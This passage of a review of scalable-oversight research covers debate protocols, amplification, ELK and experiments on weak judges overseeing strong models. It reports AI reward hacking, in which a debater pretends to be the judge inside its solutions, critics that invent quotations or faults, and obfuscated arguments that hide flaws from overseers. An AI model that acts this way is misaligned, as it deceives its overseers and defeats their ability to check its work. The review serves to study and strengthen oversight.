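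The debaters could try to expand only the part in dispute. Alice would write out the AI's million steps, Bob would choose one, and Alice would expand that step into a million smaller ones for Bob to choose from. They would go through two million steps instead of a trillion. But Bob has to choose the right step from the first million, and Alice can use an obfuscated argument to prevent that.

The follow-up suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer. For some problems, though, it is hard to construct a case that has a known answer and looks like the real ones. One of the proposers said in the discussion that they didn't know how to make this protocol work, but that they had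 found another with better properties.

### Letting Bob be unsure

The better protocol was prover-estimator debate, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the two debaters repeat four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
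4. The debate moves to that subclaim, unless it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points if Bob's estimates differ from his earlier ones, or from the final human judgement, in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she predicted the wrong direction.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know which interval contains the factor either, so she will almost certainly pick one that doesn't. Bob's estimate for that interval is only 0.1 percentage points too low, so Alice gains very little. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one in a million. Bob can therefore defeat a false argument without finding its flaw.

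But Bob could use the same freedom to defeat a true argument, by hiding one large lie in many small errors. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest Alice to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

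The July 2026 revision corrected this definition of stability, because the earlier one had led to an error in the main theorem. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described a protocol in which Bob could estimate the probability of each subclaim assuming the earlier ones were true. The mistaken definition used these conditional probabilities. The corrected one uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each subclaim is wrong considered by itself. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the revision's authors, found and fixed the error.

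The theorem also limits how much computation Bob needs. For any strategy that Alice adopts, there is a strategy for Bob that takes on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

operations, each of which may be a call to Alice's own model. Here n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels, and η is how much Alice might still gain by lying. The exponential factor arises because Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The part that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and almost 11 billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts at a time, rather than 1,000 intervals.

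The bound can still be enormous. For a question of 1,000 bits, ten levels with three subclaims each, and ρ = 1.5, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ operations to guarantee that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly. That figure must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. It is an upper limit, and a trained Bob might need far less. But the proof doesn't show that training would find such a Bob with little computation. It constructs him using the true answers at every step, and obtaining those would take exponential computation.

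If an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it whether it is true or false. In the SmartVault, this would protect the diamond but could lead the owner to reject many good plans. The protection is also incomplete. The theorem guarantees correct answers on average over a range of questions, but the vault's AI searches for plans that look good and might find one of the few cases where the reporter is wrong.

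### Measuring how delicate an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The protocol's guarantee applies to every question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does.

Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she also says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it.

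To measure delicacy, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to be equivalent to stability. Call a set of subclaims B "critical" if reversing all of Alice's answers in that set would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

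ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the subclaims in B is at least 1 for every critical set B.

Bob then picks one subclaim, choosing each with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their weights tᵢ add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrongly answered one. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which answers are wrong.

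If the debate has d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The developer therefore needs to repeat the debate roughly ρ^d times, whereas checking the whole tree of subclaims would take q^d judgements.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says 66 do. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 4. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to make the claim false. Each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

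The table assumes that the debate has three levels and that Alice's argument has the same form at each one.

| Alice's argument at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Repetitions (ρ³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 subclaims must be true, and all 99 are | 50 | About 2 | 8 |
| Most must be true, and 66 are | 17 | About 4 | 64 |
| Most must be true, and 50 are | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true, and they are | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

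Checking the whole tree also takes 970,299 judgements, so debate saves many judgements in the first two cases and none in the last. With ρ³ repetitions, Bob catches a lie at least 63% of the time. To raise this to 99%, the developer needs about 4.6 times as many repetitions. That is 293 when 66 subclaims are true and about 576,000 when 50 are.

These figures count debates, each of which ends with one human judgement. The debaters' computation is larger, because Alice has to answer 99 subclaims at each of three levels, which makes 19,008 answers over 64 repetitions. If each answer takes as much computation as the original question, a developer who checks one answer in a million this way adds about 2% to the computation needed to produce the answers. Checking every answer would multiply the computation by about 19,000. Debate could therefore meet ARC's standard only if the developer needed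 to check a very small share of cases.

The last row of the table matters for ELK because a plan to fake the camera's picture might work through a single chain of causes, in which an arm moves, a voltage changes and a chip repeats an old image. An explanation of such a plan, like a mathematical proof, fails if any step is wrong. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes arguments of this kind. The corrected definition allows them, but debating them takes no less computing than checking the whole tree.

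Alice may be able to make her argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. In the vault, this evidence might come from several sensors that the plan can't affect in the same way. But the judge would need reason to believe that the evidence was independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving also don't know how often debaters could find enough of it in practice.

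### Why a better protocol may not exist

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask or predict what a person would say about a question but can't inspect the process that produces the answer. All the earlier theorems about debate make this assumption.

The proof lets an honest Bob and the judge work together and see the whole tree of subclaims. They may ask for a human judgement on m of the smallest subclaims, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. If the smallest subclaims are all different, some set of errors would reverse the conclusion, and they have at most an m/ρ^d chance of finding it. When ρ is 4 and the tree has three levels, 16 questions give them at most a 25% chance.

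This result counts questions, so it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard for computers. It is consistent with the logarithmic limit on the judge's reading because it counts Bob's questions too. Bob answers most of his own questions by predicting human judgement, which takes computation but none of the judge's time. One human judgement is enough if the debaters write out the whole tree, but they must then do all the work of producing it.

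A protocol that did not treat human judgement as a black box could avoid the limit. Mathematicians have much stronger methods for checking a computation when they have its code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like code. They suggest that weaker assumptions about human judgement might still help, or that Bob might somehow exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

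### Checking one AI without an opponent

If an argument can survive some errors, a judge may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally able AIs, at least one of which has an incentive to be truthful. They replace the opponent with cryptography and spot checks.

The method applies to a computation that uses many human judgements but is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of those judgements are wrong. The AI first publishes a short code that commits it to a complete list of the questions and answers it used, so that it can't change the list later. It then gives a short cryptographic proof, which an ordinary computer can check, that these answers lead to its conclusion. Finally, people check a random sample of the answers.

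The number of human judgements needed is proportional to 1/ε. If the result stays correct when up to 1% of the answers are wrong (ε = 0.01), a false result requires errors in more than 1% of them. A random sample of 459 answers would then include at least one error 99% of the time, whether there were 10,000 answers or ten billion. This version assumes that the AI can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against an AI with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the checker.

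A separate method handles computations that consult a database instead of human judges. If a suitable algebraic formula can represent the database, the checker needs to look up only one value, even if the computation isn't robust. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this algebraic structure.

The approach has the same weakness as debate when the conclusion depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI method of this kind can work for all computations, because a checker may have to verify every judgement. They consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could reverse isn't very meaningful. A developer can make a computation more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

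Even without an opponent, the AI has to carry out the whole computation and list every judgement it uses, as in doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues' protocol is more flexible because Alice can split up claims as the debate proceeds and doesn't have to write out the parts that Bob doesn't pursue.

### What a debater can't put into an argument

All these results start with a claim that an honest AI can already support. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the guarantee that honest Alice can win assumes that she can answer every subclaim in her argument. The theorems limit how much work it takes to check that argument, but not how much it takes to turn what a network has learned into an argument that people can judge.

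ARC's objection concerns the computing needed to find explanations before people check them. Even if people could check finished explanations effortlessly, the developer in the example of the 1,000 physical effects still wouldn't have enough computing to find explanations for all of the ten most obscure effects.

Barnes and Christiano broadly distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by learning patterns from data. Debate mainly checks the first kind. An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally sure.

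Barnes returned to the obfuscated arguments problem in 2025. She praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but said it should not much change anyone's view of the problem. She saw two sources of hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Or a future protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to tell which part would contain a flaw. That would make some long, delicate arguments trustworthy, but Barnes wrote that it "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because models might still know things for which no human-understandable argument exists.

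She mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without any example translations. It might know that a translation is right because it fits countless patterns in both languages, but have no short argument for it. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful, suggesting that a false translation might soon contradict itself. Bob could then point to the contradiction even if he couldn't explain how he knew the right translation.

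Bob also has to know what Alice knows. Irving explained in the 2025 discussion that the theory assumes two debaters with similar abilities and the same learned shortcuts, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't counter. He suggested using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's internal activity. Two reporters attached to the same predictor would come close to this arrangement, but that would only give them the same knowledge, not a way to explain it to the judge.

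For decisions that no small or robust argument can justify, Barnes and Christiano saw two options. Developers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data without checking each case by debate. For the second option, they were considering imitative generalization, which they then called "learning the prior". They thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably be better than more debates between people for investigating it.

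## What experiments show about the gains and costs of amplification and debate

Researchers usually test amplification and debate on questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often each method is right. Fewer have measured the resources the extra accuracy requires, and they count different ones, such as computation, training steps, words read or money.

### Amplification on small problems

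Christiano and colleagues tested IDA in 2018 on five algorithmic tasks. In one, a model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to output an item's position after a given number of shuffles. A short program took the place of the person. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, it queried the position after 20, then queried where another 20 would move an item from there. A second model was trained to imitate the program, which had to run only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. The main model was trained on the combined answers, without an answer key.

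For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on tens of millions of correct answers. IDA learned the tasks with modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. The computation doubles because IDA also has to produce its training answers. Each answer takes three to ten calls to both models, but training uses it about ten times, so producing an answer takes about as much computation as learning from it.

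An overhead that stayed at 100% as models grew would not meet ARC's ideal of a sublinear overhead. But the comparison favours the benchmark, because IDA is meant for tasks where nobody could supply millions of correct answers. The experiment also left out the hardest part, since the program already had a method for splitting every question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment gave no evidence about whether people can split real problems.

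*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested amplification without distillation, using human participants. They answered questions by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and did substantially better than either the assistant or the participants alone.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Many debate experiments use a design called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises an expert. If the non-expert's answers become about as accurate as the expert's, debate might also help people supervise an AI that knows more than anyone.

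Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science fiction stories to create the gap in expertise between debaters and judge in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters read a story and defended different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who had to defend an answer chosen at random. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

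Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took less of their time, with 2.7 rounds on average instead of 4.0 and 68% as much text. The researchers scored judges on accuracy and speed together:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who said "50%" and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure only debate was worth their time.

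When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story in each round and often repeated itself. It was also less convincing than people when defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a person did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Each debater wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Two debaters arguing for three rounds therefore wrote 96 drafts per question. The human judges spent over a thousand hours on the study.

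| Study | Experts | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a quotation can refute it.

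In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out a weakness in the comparison: the AI judge had believed consultants about 90% of the time. He and two colleagues therefore trained a better judge, then trained debaters by self-play without an answer key. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, while training consultants brought no such gain.

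### Judges who can see the whole problem

The SmartVault's owner can see the plan and the camera's picture but may not understand them, which is different from not having read a story. Experiments in which a weaker judge sees the whole problem are closer to the owner's situation.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on stories, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Letting the judge answer without help takes less computation, so debate is worth running only if it does better. It didn't consistently do better unless the debaters had information the judge lacked, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

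*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and helps to explain these mixed results. In the debates, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy sessions, the strong model defended its own solution without a critic, which is a fairer comparison than making a consultant defend an answer chosen at random.

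The table shows the gain in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the work themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
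| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism. With only five pairs, other differences between the models might explain the pattern. The gain also depends on the instructions. A simpler prompt reduced the third pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3.

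Elasky and colleagues also found that debate can use less computation, because a single criticism produced almost the whole gain. With further rounds, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Giving the judge two consultants, to match the computation used by debate, didn't close the gap on programming problems, so the extra computation in debate helped because it was used for criticism.

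This is good news about cost, but it does not test the theoretical case for debate, which depends on narrowing a dispute over many rounds. One criticism may have been enough to reveal most mistakes here.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and had about half their judges start with a false view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, using at most 600 words in total.

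Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Combining several judges through weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but took more human time for each question. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

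*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19, with 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy among both sceptics and people who accepted the scientific consensus.

AI judges would have to decide most debates in training, and Carro and colleagues found mixed results with them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall may be due to chance. Combining more AI judges didn't significantly help. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works with human judges will also work with AI judges.

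### Training on the verdicts

Debate is meant for training AI, so better verdicts matter mainly if they lead to better models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. One debater, Alice, solved difficult mathematics problems, and the other, Bob, criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged whether her answer was right, and its verdict determined both debaters' rewards. In the simpler comparison method, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

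Under the simpler method, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). She inserted comments in which she pretended to be the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. The human simulator in ELK is a similar failure.

With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed near it much longer. This helps because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

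| What determined Alice's reward | Her best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without debate | 72.6% |
| The judge, after debate | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

Whether these figures make debate competitive depends on the developer's alternative. If the developer has an answer key, the unaligned benchmark is the model trained on it, and debate is 2.6 points behind. Without an answer key, the benchmark is the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, and debate is 2.1 points ahead.

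Debate also took more training steps. To keep training stable, the researchers made each adjustment to the network a quarter of the usual size, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. If progress were proportional to both, debate would need eight times as many steps, though real training is less predictable. Using separate networks for Alice and Bob would avoid interference between their roles but double the memory. Michael expects debate to need as much investment as developers already put into training models on human feedback, including a lot of human judging.

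The training didn't make Bob honest. In early runs, he won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also left him less room to explain subtle mistakes. Even then, he raised trivial objections, and against a weaker judge he invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made up for some of the weaker judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them.

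In a further test that bears directly on ELK, the researchers used an answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to say accurately whether Alice was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for Bob to learn from.

### Is it worth training the critic?

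Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a cheaper stand-in for debate training in 2026. It had a model write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, then selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. That is expensive for answering one question, but the method lets researchers compare many versions of debate without training a model for each.

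Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the best criticisms added almost nothing, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after early training runs in which critics that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than the simpler method's. The conclusions may differ because training puts far more pressure on a critic than choosing among 50 solutions does. Arcadia Alignment acknowledged that its tests might not have gone far enough for a better critic to matter.

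Arcadia Alignment also compared debate with letting the solver think for longer, using the same number of tokens (words or parts of words). Debate did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but longer thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs. The study used only 28 questions, but it shows why debate should be compared with other uses of the same computation, not just with a single quick answer.

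### Criticism that made a model more capable

A developer gives up little by using a safety method that also improves the product. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used layers of criticism to train a model that is better at mathematics. They couldn't rely only on rewarding correct final answers, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and many proofs don't end in a number to check.

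They trained the system in four stages:

1. Mathematicians graded sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model called the verifier learned to find faults and predict the grades.
2. The verifier could predict the right grade while inventing faults, so a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade.
3. A third model learned to write proofs and assess them, with the verifier supplying its rewards.
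4. The new proofs gave the verifier harder cases to train on, and the cycle repeated.

The average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the second stage. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, so part of the rise could reflect criticisms that matched its scoring without being better.

The third stage rewarded the model for admitting its mistakes. The proof's grade made up 76% of the reward, and an accurate self-assessment made up 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof and correctly said so could earn 0.24 out of a maximum of 1, while one that called the same proof perfect earned nothing.

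In the last two rounds of training, the system produced all the labels itself. It criticised each proof many times and used further checks to discard unfounded criticisms. A proof received a low grade if enough criticisms remained, and full marks if none did. The researchers reported that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The best human score was 90. The model's result took a great deal of computation. The search began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then added 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. If every revised proof also received 64 checks, a full search would take about 530,000 checks for one problem.

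Li and colleagues describe this as a debate-like training protocol, although the critics in it learn to match experts' grades instead of competing for a verdict. *Agon*, a method from 2026, is closer to a competition because rival models grade one another's reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, its success rate was twice that of a standard form of reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that the benefits of some oversight could make up for the resources it uses. But they apply to work whose quality depends on what the model has written down. A critic can find a gap in a written proof, but the SmartVault's reporter can give a fluent, consistent answer that leaves out the one fact that matters.

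### Reasoning models and agent teams compared with IDA

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a team of AI agents divides the work among several models or copies of one. Both resemble amplification, because extra time or extra copies let a model solve problems it couldn't solve right away. If the developer then trains the next model on the results, the process also resembles distillation. The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 improved this way, using labels from many slow checks for the next round of training. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that trains a model to use the different arguments that arise when models discuss a problem.

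The extra computation can be large. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, each attempt at a proof could use up to 128,000 tokens. The model could make eight attempts in a row, each correcting the last, and the researchers ran 32 such series for each problem. That allows almost 33 million tokens per problem, 256 times the limit for a single attempt. Distillation could move some of this computation to training, if the next model learned to write equally good proofs at the first attempt.

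The reason for expecting IDA to be safe generally doesn't apply to these systems. In IDA, each training answer comes from steps that a person endorses. Methods such as AlphaGo Zero instead improve by pursuing an external goal like winning, which Christiano and colleagues saw as the main difference. A reasoning model rewarded for correct final answers is closer to AlphaGo Zero, because training reinforces whatever reasoning led to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it.

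DeepSeekMath-V2 is an intermediate case. Experts wrote the grading rules and graded the first proofs, and a mathematician can check each line of a finished proof, but nobody endorsed the way the model searched for the proof. In some future systems, people may not be able to read the reasoning. The next step planned for *Agon* is to let models reason together through their internal activity instead of in text.

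IDA has a weaker form of the same problem. A distilled model learns only the answers that an endorsed process produced. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2018 that the trained model might solve a task in a completely different way from the person who split it up. They considered this an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. For safety, however, it means that a person who approved the training process has not approved how the finished model works internally.

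### Longer chains of overseers

IDA also depends on each model being able to help oversee the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used four games, including debate and a game in which one side hides a flaw in computer code, and measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results.

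Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given difference in ability. Success became less likely in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Engels and colleagues then calculated how many intermediate models would give the best chance of success if each oversaw the next.

A simplified example shows why there is a best number. Suppose the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and the rules give every overseer an advantage worth 400 points. If each step covers a gap of g points, its chance of success is

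1 / (1 + 10^((g − 400)/400)).

| Oversight steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Splitting the gap into smaller steps makes each step safer but adds more chances to fail. For a total gap of 800 points, four steps work best, but the chance that all four succeed is only 33%. Adding steps also means training more models. In this example, a developer can't make oversight reliable just by paying for a longer chain and would need a better method of oversight at each step.

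### When nobody has the answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could find out when the judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice by debate without using correct answers, but they needed those answers to see that her accuracy had stopped falling. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate. That test also requires problems with known answers. In ELK, a developer could run such tests only on cases that people already understand, and would have to assume that the results applied to the rest.

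The gaps in the judges' knowledge were also easier to fill than those of the vault's owner may be. A judge who hasn't read a story can understand a quotation from it, and a model that is weak at mathematics can still check a line of algebra. But the decisive evidence about the vault may depend on a concept its owner doesn't have. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't shown debate can draw out everything the debaters know, and that some questions might lead to arguments too complex for any judge to follow.

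A human simulator could get a perfect score on tests like these, because researchers can grade an answer only if people can find out whether it is correct.

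## Whether human understanding can keep up with trained networks

ARC's objection assumes that training can give a network knowledge that would take far more computation to explain than to learn. The ELK report could support this only with an imagined successor to AlphaFold. Since then, researchers have extracted knowledge from real networks and taught some of it to people. Others are trying to do without human understanding, either by reading a network's knowledge from its internal activity or by having a computer use explanations that nobody could follow.

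### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) identified many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although the network was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players didn't already have.

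They had a rough sign that such concepts existed. In one of the network's late layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways, about 5% more than positions from grandmasters' games. They searched for the concepts in five steps:

1. AlphaZero considered a position and chose a line of play. The researchers paired it with a worse line that AlphaZero had considered.
2. They looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that was higher at every move along the chosen line, using as few of the network's units as possible. This sum was a candidate concept.
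3. They collected other positions in which the same sum separated the better line from the worse one.
4. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, to see whether the concept was teachable.
5. They kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could.

The fourth step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fifth removed 27.1% of the rest, which left about 17 of every 1,000.

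Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each studied three or four of the surviving concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, they tried to solve a set of puzzles, looked at AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
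| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king just enough for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without that weakness, White would be losing. Chess players know all the elements of this plan but would rarely think to combine them in such a position.

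Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may have learned just to look for strange moves, although players of their strength do that anyway.

The results show that people can learn some of what a superhuman network knows, but not how much, because the researchers discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network. The 97.6% doesn't measure unteachable knowledge, since many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar concepts or applied to only one position. In the earlier example of 1,000 physical effects, a search like this might find many of the 900 simple ones and none of the ten that account for most of the cost.

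Teaching a concept can take little effort once someone has found it. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the weaker version of AlphaZero reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But this comparison leaves out the work of training the stronger version and searching it for concepts. Teaching people also took many hours of analysis by some of the best players in the world.

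The grandmasters had another advantage over the SmartVault's owner because they could rely on AlphaZero's solutions. The owner could study examples in the same way, and might learn to recognize plans that tamper with the camera. But someone would first have to label those examples correctly, and the owner can't simply trust the vault's AI to do it.

Chess also offers some evidence for ARC's worry about unfamiliar concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers, which contributed most to its playing strength. The deeper layers may still contain these concepts in a form that the researchers' tools couldn't read.

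### New findings from scientific models

Models of living systems are closer to ARC's own example. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* reports that several laboratories have begun to examine large biology models for mechanisms that scientists haven't yet discovered. Researchers who studied a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease).

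This counts against the bleakest future in the ELK report, in which biologists know nothing about their networks except that they predict well. However, a biomarker is easy to check, because scientists can measure it in patients and see whether it predicts the disease without understanding the rest of the network.

To test ARC's premise, researchers would have to compare the cost of finding the biomarkers with the cost of training the model, and work out how much of the model's knowledge the biomarkers capture. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, a doctor using only the new biomarkers 80%, and guessing 50%. The biomarkers account for three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. The remaining quarter could come from one more biomarker, or from thousands of faint patterns that would each take a separate study to explain. Researchers can't tell which from a list of discoveries,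 because the list leaves out whatever they failed to explain.

### Proofs that people can check but may not understand

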